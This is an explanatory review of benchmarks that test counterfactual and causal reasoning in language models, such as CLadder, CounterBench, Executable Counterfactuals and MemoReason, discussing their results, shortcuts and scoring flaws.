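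In one item, the rule is that a room is dark if, and only if, someone has blown out the candle and the candle has wax. Given that the candle has wax, would the room be dark if nobody had blown it out? The answer is no, because one of the two conditions is missing. A version that contradicts common sense replaces blowing out the candle with having a brother. The rule has the same form, so the answer is still no.

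The first scores were low. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) reports original overall scores of 52.2% for GPT-3.5 and 62.0% for GPT-4. *Caliper* (Yu and Zhou, 2026) reports 44% for Meta's first LLaMA model.

Newer models do much better, especially when they reason before answering. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) used the CLadder program to generate 9,866 new questions for *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, answered 81.4% correctly without reasoning and 94.7% with it. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 84.4% without reasoning and 93.5% with it. On questions like the one about the candle, which CLadder calls deterministic counterfactuals, reasoning raised GPT-5.5's score from 70.1% to 94.0%.

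Clarke and colleagues doubt that these scores reflect causal reasoning, because the question templates allow shortcuts. Suppose an alarm rings for 42% of people who do not drink coffee and 66% of those who do, and the model must decide whether drinking coffee makes the alarm more likely to ring. For many questions of this type, the model can get the right answer by comparing the first two percentages, whatever the causal diagram. In another type, the answer depends only on whether the question contains the word "not".

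To test how well such shortcuts work, they trained a random forest, a simple classifier that combines many decision trees, on surface features such as question length, the presence of certain words and the first two probabilities. It scored 86.8%. Deleting the background conditions and the causal diagram from the questions lowered the scores of five leading language models by at most 4.2 percentage points. Even without the information needed to calculate an answer, the models scored 11 to 21 points above chance.

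CLadder's questions have been public since 2023, so developers may well have trained newer models on them, and high scores are weak evidence of causal reasoning in general. The shortcuts explain much less of the performance on deterministic counterfactuals, where the random forest scored 48.6%, no better than guessing, and GPT-5.5 with reasoning scored 94.0%. The patterns that Clarke and colleagues gave the classifier cannot account for GPT-5.5's score, though the model may have learned subtler ones. Beating chance on an incomplete question is not clear evidence of a shortcut, because someone who knows that smoking causes cancer can guess the answer to a question about smoking whose numbers are missing.

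### Caliper and the effect of familiar names

Yu and Zhou tested how much that kind of stored knowledge helps. Their method, Caliper, replaces the variable names in a CLadder question with placeholders such as X1 and X2. This is meant to leave the causal structure, the numbers and the right answer unchanged, so a language model that used only the structure and the numbers would do equally well on both versions.

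They gave 1,500 questions with everyday names, 500 from each rung, to five open models with 3.8 to 14 billion weights. The average scores were:

| Rung | Everyday names | Placeholders |
|---|---|---|
| Associational | 50.8% | 51.2% |
| Interventional | 61.8% | 54.2% |
| Counterfactual | 56.0% | 53.4% |

Scores on the interventional questions fell most for stories about familiar subjects, by 21.3 points for vaccines and 12.1 for smoking. Nine larger models with at least 70 billion weights, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Max, also lost an average of 6.7 points on these questions.

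Accuracy on counterfactual questions fell by less than 3 points. Yu and Zhou suggest that these questions contain other clues that do not depend on the names, such as the contrast between an actual and an imagined world. A simpler explanation is that the models started only six points above chance, so their accuracy had little room to fall. The same problem affects Yu and Zhou's check on CLadder's nonsense-word questions. Placeholders made almost no difference, as they had predicted, but the models were already near chance, and one had answered "no" to every interventional question.

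Renaming also made some questions unclear. In the coffee example, the altered text gives percentages for people who "drink coffee", but the question is whether "X2 coffee" makes the alarm more likely to ring. The program had replaced "drinking" but not "drink", so a reader has to guess that the two phrases are connected. Yu and Zhou acknowledge that renaming occasionally produces ungrammatical wording but think this cannot explain the overall pattern.

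They also applied a version of Caliper to CRASS, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday "what if" situations. Replacing every noun cut the average score of the nine larger models from 91.6% to 62.0%. This result is weaker evidence about causal reasoning than the CLadder result, because CRASS questions do not state their causal rules and a person would also need the nouns to answer them.

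Most of the models in the study had to answer without writing out any reasoning, so the findings apply mainly to immediate answers. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons first, lost only 3.2 points on CLadder, although about a fifth of its outputs contained no usable answer.

### CounterBench

Chen, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *CounterBench*, kept familiar names out from the start. Their test, which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2026, has 1,200 yes/no questions about five to nine events with invented names. Half the answers are yes. The questions come in five types:

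- **Basic** questions change one event.
- **Joint** questions change several events at once.
- **Nested** questions make one supposition and then a further one within it.
- **Conditional** questions add an observed fact.
- **Backdoor** questions include a common cause of the changed event and the outcome.

In one joint question, Nuv causes Splee, Blen and Druk. Plog happens only if Druk does not, and Plog causes Skrim. Either Skrim or Druk is enough to cause Zimb, which causes Yurd, which causes Wrox. Would Wrox occur without Nuv and Splee? The answer is yes, because without Nuv there is no Druk, so Plog happens, and Skrim, Zimb, Yurd and Wrox follow. A language model's written solution reached "no" because it left out the "not" and removed Plog along with Druk.

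Two doctoral students trained in causal inference averaged 97.75% on a sample of 200 questions, which took them four hours. Most language models did no better than guessing when asked directly. GPT-4o scored 52.8% and DeepSeek-V3 51.9%, while the best model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, scored 68.0%. GPT-4o mini gave the same answer to every question in four of the five question types. A prompt that laid out the steps of a causal analysis raised GPT-4o's score to 75.8%. Chen and colleagues found that 86% of the errors remaining with this prompt occurred while the model was working out the consequences, and far fewer came from misreading the causal diagram.

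Clarke and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 with a prompt that asked for a one-word answer, and found no progress. GPT-5.5 scored 51.9% without reasoning and 50.3% with it, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 49.3% without reasoning and 52.1% with it. The researchers take these results as evidence that success on CLadder does not carry over to similar questions.

That conclusion may be too strong. All the language models that Clarke and colleagues had not specially trained scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, from a small open model with 3 billion weights to GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning. A 2026 model that reasons before answering can probably follow a chain of nine events, since GPT-4o could often do so with a better prompt. A fault in the prompt or the scoring could produce the same pattern, and Clarke and colleagues do not report a test that would rule this out. Their random forest, trained only on CLadder,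 scored 79.1% on CounterBench, so CounterBench evidently has shortcuts too.

### The missing-abduction objection

Vashishtha and colleagues object to CounterBench and many other "counterfactual" tests because the questions leave no background factor to infer, which is also why they class base-9 arithmetic as interventional. The question about Nuv and Wrox omits what happened in the factual case. Its answer follows from the rules and the supposition, so it would be the same for any case. The candle question does include a fact, but it also specifies that the candle has wax, so this does not have to be inferred.

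Such questions still count as counterfactual because they have Pearl's form Y_x(u), in which the background factors u are given. Chen and colleagues define their basic questions this way. But a high score would show only that a language model can replace an equation and trace the effects, not that it can work out what was hidden in a particular case. A low score is more informative, since a model that cannot trace the effects when it has all the facts is unlikely to do so when some are missing.

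The objection applies less to CounterBench's backdoor questions, in which an event V1 causes the event X and also affects the outcome by another route. If the question says that X occurred and V1 is its only cause, V1 must have occurred too, and it stays in place when one imagines the case without X. Inferring V1 from X is a simple form of abduction. This may help explain why GPT-4o, with the step-by-step prompt, scored 80.4% on basic questions but only 60.5% on backdoor ones. Other differences between the question types could also be responsible.

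Vashishtha and colleagues also object that some CLadder questions require specialised methods, such as formulas for splitting an effect into direct and indirect parts. A wrong answer could come from misreading the diagram, choosing the wrong formula or making an arithmetic mistake, and a yes/no score does not show which.

### Programs with a hidden value

Their own test, *Executable Counterfactuals*, requires abduction because it hides one or more of a program's inputs. The program with the hidden number r, in which x = 10 gave −6, is one of its simpler examples.

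Claude 4 Sonnet drafted templates for the programs and code to fill the gaps in them, and the researchers checked both by hand. Some gaps take a whole block of code, such as a condition and the calculations that follow from it, while others take a single number or operator, so one template can produce programs with quite different structures. The researchers ran each program to make sure it worked and removed any that were too similar to others.

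The test covers four kinds of program: short ones with a few if-else branches, longer ones with more deeply nested branches, ones with a loop, and ones with three hidden values. In one of the loop problems, the program returned 36 when x was 10, and the question is what it would have returned if x had been 8. On each pass, the loop adds to two running totals, then subtracts 5 from the first whenever it is larger than the second. Checking the possibilities for the hidden value r shows that only 9 gives 36. With r = 9 and x = 8, the program returns 23.

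#### Revealing the hidden value

Each problem has a second version that uses the same code but states the hidden value. This version requires no abduction, so the difference between the two scores shows how much harder the problem becomes when the language model has to infer the value.

The researchers also wrote word problems in pairs. In one, Ravi orders catering trays at $68 each, with a 14% discount on the trays and an unstated service fee for each tray. Six trays cost $353.88, and the task is to work out what eleven would have cost. Six trays come to $350.88 after the discount, so the remaining $3 must be fees, or 50 cents a tray. Eleven trays would have cost $643.28 plus $5.50 in fees, which is $648.78. The second version of the problem gives the fee as 50 cents a tray.

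GPT-4o solved 93.1% of the word problems when the problems included the hidden value and 68.6% when they did not. Llama 3.3 70B scored 95.1% and 82.2%. The gap was smallest for Qwen2.5 72B, which scored 79.7% and 73.1%.

#### Scoring several valid answers

Sometimes more than one hidden value fits the recorded outcome. Many of the programs are designed to cause this by returning only the remainder after a division. Suppose a program has a hidden whole number r from 2 to 8. It adds r and x if r is below 5, multiplies them otherwise, and returns the remainder after dividing by 4. If x = 1 gave 3, then r could be 2 or 7. With x = 2, r = 2 gives 0 and r = 7 gives 2, so a complete answer lists both results.

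Vashishtha and colleagues use two scores. *Exact match* gives credit only if the model lists every valid answer and no others. The *F1 score* gives partial credit by combining the share of the model's answers that are valid with the share of valid answers that the model listed. In the example, answering only 0 would get no credit under exact match and an F1 score of about 67%.

#### Results

The exact-match scores on the code problems with hidden values, in per cent, were:

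| Kind of program | o4-mini | Claude 4 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short branches | 76.2 | 60.6 | 25.6 |
| Long nested branches | 90.2 | 59.0 | 32.9 |
| Three hidden values | 42.3 | 58.8 | 41.7 |
| Loops | 74.4 | 46.9 | 4.4 |

These models date from 2024 and 2025. Vashishtha and colleagues report that strong models such as o4-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet are 25 to 40 points less accurate on the hidden versions than on the revealed ones. They also write that reasoning models such as o4-mini are nearly perfect on the revealed code problems but get less than half of the hidden ones right. Their results do not support the second claim, because o4-mini and QwQ-32B, the other reasoning model they mention, fell below half only on programs with three hidden values.

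The 25-to-40-point figure is better supported, at least as an average. If o4-mini scored close to 100% on all the revealed versions, it lost about 29 points on average, with losses ranging from about 10 points on long nested branches to 58 on programs with three hidden values. One hidden value that can be any whole number from 2 to 8 has 7 possibilities, while three such values have 343 combinations to check. Some of the loss may therefore come from the length of the search, even if the model understands what it has to infer.

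Incomplete lists explain another part of it. On short branches, o4-mini had an F1 score of 91.1% but an exact match of 76.2%, and GPT-4o had an F1 score of 50.6% but an exact match of 25.6%. So in many cases the models must have found some of the valid answers but missed others or added wrong ones.

#### How the reasoning goes wrong

Vashishtha and colleagues describe three common failures in the models' written reasoning:

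- **Brute-force enumeration.** The model lists possible hidden values and runs the program on each.
- **Arbitrary assumption.** The model picks a value, such as r = 3, because the problem looks too complex to solve otherwise.
- **Unnecessary case-splitting.** The model divides the problem into more and more cases and goes round in circles.

An arbitrary assumption is plainly a failure of abduction, because it ignores the factual case. Enumeration is harder to fault. In one of their examples, the model tries values of r until the program returns the observed 120. This is slow, and the model may miss other values that fit if it stops too early, but it does use the factual case to infer the hidden value. Trying values is a natural method for the loop problem above, since the number of subtractions depends on r.

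The researchers had o4-mini grade the written reasoning from 1 to 5 on two scales. *Planning* measured whether the solution worked backwards from the record to the hidden value and then forwards to the new result. *Execution* measured whether its calculations were correct. One of the study's main findings is that larger Qwen2.5 models scored higher on execution but not on planning. The 7-billion-parameter model scored higher on planning than the 32-billion one on three of the four kinds of program, and higher than the 72-billion one on two.

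Vashishtha and colleagues conclude that larger models are better at computation but not at abduction, the step of inferring hidden values. However, under the grading instructions, only solutions that find the hidden value r by setting up an equation get the top planning mark, and those that start by listing values without using the record get the lowest. A model that searched through the values and checked each against the record could therefore lose marks even though its method works. The finding is good evidence that larger models did not use the preferred strategy more often, but weaker evidence that they were no better at inferring hidden values.

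### Which stage fails

A different way to locate the difficulty is to test each stage separately. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning*, a study accepted at the ICLR conference in 2026, did this with 11 existing sets of questions about text, images, arithmetic and code. They divided the work into four tasks:

1. identify the cause, the outcome, any intermediate variable and any other relevant condition;
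2. draw the causal diagram that connects them;
3. identify what the question supposes to be different;
4. predict the new intermediate variable and the new outcome.

For each task, the language model received the correct results of the earlier tasks, so that a mistake in one would not cause mistakes in the next.

Drawing the diagram was easy for the models, with F1 scores mostly above 90%. That is unsurprising, because the diagrams follow a standard pattern once the variables are known. The models were also generally good at spotting the changed condition. They had more trouble identifying the variables, especially the intermediate one, which the text often leaves unstated. Predicting the outcome was also difficult. GPT-5's F1 scores ranged from 88.0% on CRASS to 69.4% on a set of code-writing problems, and Llama 4 Scout's ranged from 63.5% to 39.2%.

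Yang and colleagues conclude that language models cannot reason along causal chains even when they have the causal diagram. Llama 4 Scout's results on CRASS fit this conclusion well, as it scored 87.4% at identifying the actual outcome but only 63.5% at predicting the imagined one. GPT-5's scores were closer, at 91.7% and 88.0%. On a set of problems about running code, GPT-5 scored slightly higher on the imagined outcome (71.5%) than on the actual one (67.4%), so its main difficulty there seems to have been with the code itself.

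The marking may also have been too strict in places. In one example, a marathon runner collapses and the expected intermediate variable is dehydration. Yang and colleagues treat "overexertion" as a mistake, though many readers would accept it. Unlike a program's output, such an answer depends on the judgement of whoever wrote the key.

None of the four tasks tests abduction, the step in a full counterfactual calculation that uses the actual outcome as evidence about background factors. Yang and colleagues give the example of a student from a low-income family who had no tutoring, studied for 5 hours a week and scored 78 in an exam. They calculate that with tutoring the student would have studied for 9 hours and scored 85. Their formula uses only family income and tutoring, so it ignores what the actual score suggests about the student's ability and other background factors. It would give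 85 for any student from a low-income family who received tutoring, even one who had scored 95 without it. The study can therefore show where a model fails to trace effects, but not whether it can learn from the particular case.

### Equations that nobody supplies

Even a perfect score on *Executable Counterfactuals* would not show whether a language model knows which causes operate in the world. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) makes this point about CLadder, whose questions supply both the causal diagram and the numbers. Such a test measures how well the model carries out a calculation. In the version of the candle story with the brother, a model gets full marks for accepting that having a brother helps to darken the room, whether or not it knows that brothers have no such effect.

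The doctor whose patient died on drug A has no program that gives the equations linking treatment to survival. Two language models asked about this case could both carry out the three steps correctly and still disagree about whether drug B would have saved the patient, because they started from different equations.

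## Tests whose premise contradicts what the model knows

Many everyday counterfactual questions state only the changed condition, so whoever answers must supply the other facts from memory. In *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) give the simple example of asking which country the Eiffel Tower would be in if Paris were in Italy.

When asked which country the Eiffel Tower would be in if Paris were in Italy, a language model should answer Italy. To do so, it has to set aside the stored fact that Paris is in France, which Yamin and colleagues call *contextual override*, and still use the stored fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, which they call *selective retrieval*. A model that answers "France" has failed at contextual override, while one that discards everything it has learned about Paris cannot connect the tower with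 Italy.

This resembles replacing one equation in a structural causal model and keeping the rest, but, as in most CounterBench questions, there is no background factor to infer. A high score would therefore show that a model can set aside its stored facts when a question requires it, but not that it can perform abduction. That ability is still useful, for instance when a real policy had the opposite effect from what most people would expect.

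The question also assumes that facts are independent of each other. A historian might object that Eiffel's company built the tower for a French world's fair, so if Paris were in Italy, the tower might never have been built there.

### Four kinds of premise

Yamin and colleagues tested models with yes/no questions about causes. Each prompt asks the model to assume that one event causes another, and then asks whether some event causes a further one. The premises are of four kinds:

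| Premise | Example | Question | Accuracy without fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with stored knowledge | Excessive rain causes flooding | Does excessive rain cause infrastructure damage? | 90% or more |
| Adds a new fact | Excessive rain causes Timmy to eat vegetables | Does excessive rain improve Timmy's health? | 60–75% |
| Contradicts stored knowledge | Excessive rain causes deserts to expand | Does excessive rain promote cactus growth? | about 50% |
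| Irrelevant | Fatty food causes heart attacks | Does excessive rain lead to flooding? | high, and nearly 100% for GPT-5 Thinking |

Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-4o, with and without chain of thought, and GPT-5 Thinking, OpenAI's 2025 reasoning model. Even GPT-5 Thinking scored at about chance when the premise contradicted its stored knowledge. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o on 160 counterfactual examples with written reasoning. This raised its accuracy to about 90% when the premise added a new fact, but made little difference when the premise contradicted a fact the model already knew.

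A model can make two opposite errors on these tests. In *context-ignoring*, it answers from stored facts and disregards the premise. In *context-overfitting*, it follows the premise even when the premise is irrelevant to the question.

Models score much lower when the premise contradicts what they know than when it agrees, but the score of 50% is harder to interpret. If accepting the premise always reversed the answer, a model that ignored every premise would score 0%. A score near 50% could mean that models follow the premise about half the time, which is roughly how Yamin and colleagues describe it, or that some of the expected answers are doubtful.

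The cactus question shows how that might happen. Cacti grow in deserts, so the expected answer is presumably yes. But the premise does not cancel the other effects of rain, and a careful reader could reply that too much water kills cacti. The researchers had a language model generate the chains of events, using prompts with examples such as cancer leading to a longer life. They report no human scores. In one prompt, they also invite the model to "extrapolate beyond the given context", which could encourage it to use the stored facts it is supposed to set aside.

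### Small networks trained from scratch

Developers train commercial models to be accurate as well as helpful, and Yamin and colleagues suspected that this makes the models less likely to accept a false premise. To remove that influence, they trained small transformers from scratch on facts about an invented world. Each basic fact linked two entities, and two links could be combined to infer a further fact. For example, if the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and Paris is in France, then the tower is in France. The transformers saw all the individual links and some of the two-link facts, and training continued until they could infer two-link facts they had never seen.

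The researchers then fine-tuned the networks on two-link questions that came with a changed fact. They used equal numbers of three types, which they illustrate with real places:

- **First-hop premise.** If Paris were in Spain, what language would people speak there? The premise changes the first link, and the network has to retrieve the second, from Spain to Spanish.
- **Second-hop premise.** If Paris were in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand? The network has to retrieve the first link, from the tower to Paris, before it can tell that the premise matters.
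- **Irrelevant premise.** If New York were in Canada, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand? The answer is still France.

Early in fine-tuning, the networks learned to repeat the entity the premise introduced. This shortcut answers every second-hop question correctly, and accuracy on those questions was high at first but fell with further training. The shortcut fails when the premise is irrelevant, and accuracy on those questions was never high, even though a third of the fine-tuning examples had irrelevant premises. The networks could combine a new fact with stored ones but did not learn when to ignore the new fact.

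The same shortcut works on the original Paris question, because the prompt contains the word "Italy". A correct answer is therefore weak evidence of either ability unless the model also gets the New York version right.

Yamin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on counterfactuals can damage stored knowledge. As a check, they fine-tuned the networks on another new task, writing out both links of an ordinary fact before answering. The networks reached 100% accuracy on unseen examples, so fine-tuning does not always erase stored facts. The evidence that counterfactual examples erase them is indirect, because a wrong answer about New York and the Eiffel Tower could mean either that the network lost the fact that Paris is in France or that it kept the fact but copied "Canada" from the prompt.

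The timing of the training made a large difference. When the researchers mixed counterfactual questions into pretraining, accuracy approached 100% even on the hardest type of question. The networks learned faster when a special marker identified the counterfactual questions. A small transformer can therefore learn both to override a fact and to recognise when a premise is irrelevant, at least when every question involves two links and at most one of them changes.

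The small networks relied too much on the premise, whereas the commercial models had most trouble accepting it. Yamin and colleagues attribute the difference to commercial models being trained for accuracy. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by giving the small networks similar training.

### Word cues and altered rules

Before Yamin and colleagues' study, Li, Yu and Ettinger (2023) asked whether a model that accepts a false premise has understood it. In *Counterfactual reasoning: Testing language models' understanding of hypothetical scenarios*, they gave five models short texts such as "If cats were vegetarians, people would love them. Families would feed cats with ...". They then compared the probabilities that each model gave to "cabbages" and "fish" as the next word. On more than 10,000 items, GPT-3 preferred endings like "cabbages" 71.3% of the time after a counterfactual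 premise and 2.5% of the time after a true one, such as cats being carnivores.

A model could do this just by associating "vegetarians" with "cabbages". The researchers therefore kept the premise and began the next sentence with "In reality", which makes fish the right ending. GPT-3's preference for cabbages fell to 28.0%. The other models' preferences hardly changed. RoBERTa's, for example, went from 61.4% to 57.3%. Most of these models were evidently responding to the nearby word. On a small set of items from a psychology experiment, even GPT-3's preference fell only from 68.8% to 56.2%.

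In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu and colleagues changed the rules of a familiar task rather than a fact about the world. The March 2023 version of GPT-4, using chain of thought, added two-digit numbers correctly 98.2% of the time in base 10 but only 38.6% of the time in base 9. It could name the next number in base 9 correctly 90% of the time, so it had mostly understood the instruction.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that sums in base 9 are slightly longer on average, but length does not explain the whole pattern. GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to 10 but rare. Its score in base 9 rose to 88.4% when the prompt included 16 worked examples, so it could do most of these sums but did not do them reliably from the instruction alone.

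In another of their tasks, which is closer to the Paris question, they rewrote the premises of 81 logic problems to violate common sense, and GPT-4's accuracy fell from 98.8% to 82.7%. *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (Joishy, 2025) later reported a similar loss, an average of 14% across eleven models, on logic problems that contradicted stored knowledge. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) reported steeper falls for two small models trained with reinforcement learning, from 74.8% to 41.2% and from 64.2% to 36.0%, on problems whose rules contradicted what the models had memorised.

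### Documents with invented names

A lower score on counterfactual problems is hard to interpret if those problems are also more difficult in other ways. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism of CofCA, an earlier benchmark that used different passages and questions for its real and invented cases. The paper's own benchmark pairs each real document with invented versions of it.

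Researchers took the opening sections of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects and wrote 12 questions about each. A program replaced the names, numbers and dates to produce ten invented versions of each document. Rules kept each version coherent, so that events stayed in order and the dead and injured still added up to the total casualties. In one invented document, a country regains its freedom in 1938 and forms a new council in 1949, and the question asks how many years passed in between. The subtraction is the same as in the original article, but with different dates.

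All nine models did worse on the invented versions, but not by much:

| Model | Real documents | Invented documents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.67% | 92.30% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 93.67% | 90.28% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 91.75% | 88.80% |
| OLMo-3 7B Think | 80.92% | 75.61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.25% | 76.88% |

These averages include questions whose answers stay the same and questions that the document does not answer. On questions that required reasoning and whose answers did change, the nine models each lost 6.5 to 8.1 points, all statistically significant losses. More reasoning did not close the gap, which for GPT-OSS 20B was 3.10 points at low reasoning effort and 4.36 at high effort.

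When the models failed reasoning questions about an invented document, their wrong answers matched the real-world answer only 1.0% to 3.2% of the time. Such matches should be common if the models were recalling answers from the real article. The rate stayed about as low when the researchers changed only the numbers and dates, even though the real names could still cue the old answer. Familiar names evidently help a model reason about a document in some way other than by recalling the answer, but Tighidet and colleagues leave open how.

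Most of the invented documents do not contradict anything a model knows, because no model has stored facts about a country that does not exist. A document in which some entities remain real and others change is a better test of conflict. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 91.88% when the program had replaced 80% of the entities and 92.30% when it had replaced all of them. Five other models showed a similar pattern, with differences of less than one point, and a seventh barely changed. In this test, therefore, conflict lowered scores very little, if at all, beyond the drop caused by unfamiliar names.

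### Sentences written from false data

Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, asked models only to turn a set of simple facts, each with a subject, a relation and an object, into sentences. The facts came from Czech and Slovak sources. A counterfactual version swapped in other real names, places or dates, and a fictional version used invented ones. Nine open models wrote the sentences in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a language with about 25,000 speakers.

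Kimi K3, another language model, scored each text from 1 to 5 for how faithfully it reproduced the input. The average was 4.49 for true facts and 4.44 for counterfactual ones, a difference of about 1% of the scale. Telling the models to treat the input as authoritative and not to correct it did not reduce the difference.

In some clear cases of conflict, Llama 4 Scout followed what it knew instead of the data. When the data put the Battle of White Mountain in 2013, it wrote the true date, 1620. It also rejected 1848 as the release date of an album by the singer Karel Kryl because Kryl had not been born by then. Both corrections are errors in this task, as they would be in an answer to a counterfactual question, even though a reader might welcome them.

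Such cases may have been rare because the inputs used obscure local facts, and a false date does not contradict what a model knows if it never learned the true one. When Kochelka and colleagues asked the models to sort the inputs into true, counterfactual and fictional, the best model was right 54.2% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing. But lack of knowledge is probably not the whole explanation, because the two largest models averaged almost the same score on inputs they took to be true (4.94) as on those they took to be counterfactual (4.92).

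The choice of judge changed the result much more. When DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview scored the same texts, the penalty for counterfactual input was 0.177 points, more than three times as large. To decide which judge to trust, the researchers hand-scored 108 texts that they had not used to refine the judges' instructions. Kimi's agreement with the hand scores was 0.711 and DeepSeek's was 0.350, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. If the study had used only DeepSeek, it would have appeared to show a clear conflict between the input and the models' stored knowledge.

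Even Kimi's scores may exaggerate the effect. Across all the texts that the researchers scored by hand, Kimi's scores were higher than theirs by 0.35 points for true input but by only 0.16 for counterfactual input. This 0.19-point difference is almost four times the penalty in Kimi's scores, so the remaining penalty could come entirely from the judge, although the hand-scored sample contained more poor texts than the full set.

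### Why the findings disagree

Contradicting premises reduced GPT-5 Thinking's accuracy to about chance in the 2025 study by Yamin and colleagues, while the two studies from 2026 found small losses. Better models probably don't explain the difference, because Llama 3.1 8B, a model from 2024, followed much the same pattern as GPT-4o on Yamin and colleagues' questions but lost only 6.6 points on MemoReason's reasoning questions with changed answers.

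The tasks differ much more than the models do. MemoReason gives the model a document with every fact it needs and an instruction to use nothing else. The sentence-writing task is much the same. In both tasks, the model has to accept what it reads but does not have to decide which stored facts still hold. The Paris question requires both, so a model could do well on the 2026 tests and still fail it.

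Instructions about which source to trust also strongly affect models' answers. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked five models 450 factual questions, each after a sentence that stated a wrong answer. With no further instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated the wrong answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 repeated it 98.4% of the time. When the models first gave their own answer and then read that a new source disagreed, the rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%. In a separate experiment, models told to use only the document almost always followed it, while models told to use their own knowledge still followed it between 6% and 71% of the time. Yamin and colleagues told models to assume the premise but did not say which stored facts to keep.

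These rates also show how easily a model can copy an answer from the prompt. The contradicting sentence contains the answer, so the model does not have to reason from it. The cactus question requires a further step from the premise, which depends on stored knowledge.

Results also depend on how believable the premise is. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) rewrote passages to contradict each model's beliefs, sometimes plausibly and sometimes absurdly. In one absurd passage, a dance party caused the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. Contradiction made little difference when models only had to copy out a sentence. When they had to answer questions from the passage alone, GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower with absurd passages than with ones that agreed with its beliefs. When it had to ignore the passage and use its own knowledge, its accuracy fell from 89.2% to 33.7% with plausible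 falsehoods, but only to 71.8% with absurd ones. Yamin and colleagues may have found such a large effect partly because premises like rain that spreads deserts are not believable, unlike MemoReason's invented names and dates.

The distinction between supposing and believing may also explain why two studies disagree. Li and colleagues found that models accepted a counterfactual premise more readily when they knew the real fact well. Jeripity Venkata found the opposite. After first giving its own answer, Llama 4 Maverick adopted the wrong answer 84.6% of the time for obscure subjects and 53.8% for famous ones. Jeripity Venkata gave the model false statements, which someone who knows the truth has good reason to doubt. A supposition such as "If cats were vegetarians" is not a claim about real cats, so knowing what cats eat is no reason to reject it. This explanation is tentative because the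 two studies also used very different models and methods.

Weaker controls probably account for some of the gap too. Yamin and colleagues' agreeing and contradicting questions concern different events, so the contradicting ones may be harder or less clear even for a reader who accepts the premise. MemoReason rules this out by keeping the document and the question the same. The task seems to be the main cause of the disagreement, but none of these studies separates its effect from that of the controls. Separating them would take matched questions that require both override and selective retrieval. For example, researchers could ask current models where the Eiffel Tower would stand if Paris were in Italy, if Paris were in France and if New York were in Canada, and repeat the test for hundreds of other landmarks.

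## Tests in ordinary prose

To predict how a change would affect an ordinary story, a reader has to work out which events caused which. *Counterfactual Story Reasoning and Generation* (Qin, Bosselut and colleagues, 2019) introduced a test of this called TimeTravel. Each item has a five-sentence story and a replacement for its second sentence, and the model must rewrite the last three sentences to fit, with as few changes as possible. In one story, Pierre loves Halloween, decides to be a vampire and gets a black cape. If he had decided to be a werewolf, a brown sweater would have suited him better.

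BLEU, the usual score for such rewrites, was misleading. It counts the short runs of words that a model's ending shares with a human-written one. The human writers had changed the original endings as little as possible, so a model could score well by copying the originals. OpenAI's first GPT model, after fine-tuning on human rewrites, had the highest BLEU score of the 14 versions in the study, 80.1, while the human endings scored 65.1. Yet human raters gave this model the lowest mark for how well its endings fit the changed condition, 1.46 on a three-point scale, compared with 2.52 for the human endings. Across a sample of 800 endings, the correlation between BLEU and this mark was slightly negative (−0.18).

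One output shows how copying goes wrong. In the original story, a boy trips over another player in a soccer match, apologises and plays the best game of his life. In the altered version, he takes up the guitar, and a fine-tuned GPT-2 wrote that he trips over the guitar and plays the best song of his life.

Sources disagree about how many human-written endings TimeTravel provides. Raghavan and colleagues write that it compares each answer with a single correct ending, while *Unsupervised Editing for Counterfactual Stories* (2021) counts three or four per story in the evaluation sets. Even four endings cannot cover all the valid ones. Researchers still use TimeTravel to train models, as in *DTO* (2026).

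CRASS, which Frohberg and Binder published in 2022, uses multiple-choice questions to avoid the scoring problem. Each question gives a situation, a changed condition and three possible consequences, one of which is right. *Causality for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that CRASS has 274 questions. A program can mark the answers exactly, but the model only has to recognise a good consequence. Qin and colleagues had chosen a writing task partly because models often learn accidental differences between right and wrong options. The larger models in Yu and Zhou's study also scored high on CRASS, which leaves little room for improvement.

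### CoBe

CoBe, a 2026 benchmark by Raghavan and colleagues at Columbia University, also tests rewriting but uses a checklist instead of a reference ending. It has 2,377 scenarios of about 38 words each, on subjects from medicine to entertainment. The researchers wrote a core set, produced variations with the help of language models and checked the results by hand. The checklist for each scenario lists the events that should change and those that should not.

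Every request for the model to rewrite the text comes in three phrasings. The rewrite should be "based on what would have happened instead had" the condition been different, reflect "what happens if" it had been different, or illustrate "what would have occurred".

The scenarios also vary in causal structure. About half are chains, in which each event causes the next, and about a quarter are colliders, in which separate causes share an effect. Others are forks, where one cause has several effects, or diamonds, where a cause reaches the same outcome by two routes. In nearly 5% of the scenarios, two events occur together but neither causes the other. The rest combine several patterns.

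An answer fails if it contains any of five errors:

| Error | Scenario and changed condition | Faulty rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Changing an event that is not downstream | Steel with a high carbon content turns brittle and breaks in forging. Suppose it had not broken. | The carbon content is now ideal. |
| Leaving a downstream event unchanged | Rain soaks the field and stops soccer practice. Suppose it had been badminton practice. | The court is too wet, so practice is off. |
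| Using the wrong connecting word | A heatwave overheats a server room and a website fails. Suppose the room had not overheated. | "Due to" the heatwave, the temperature stayed stable. |
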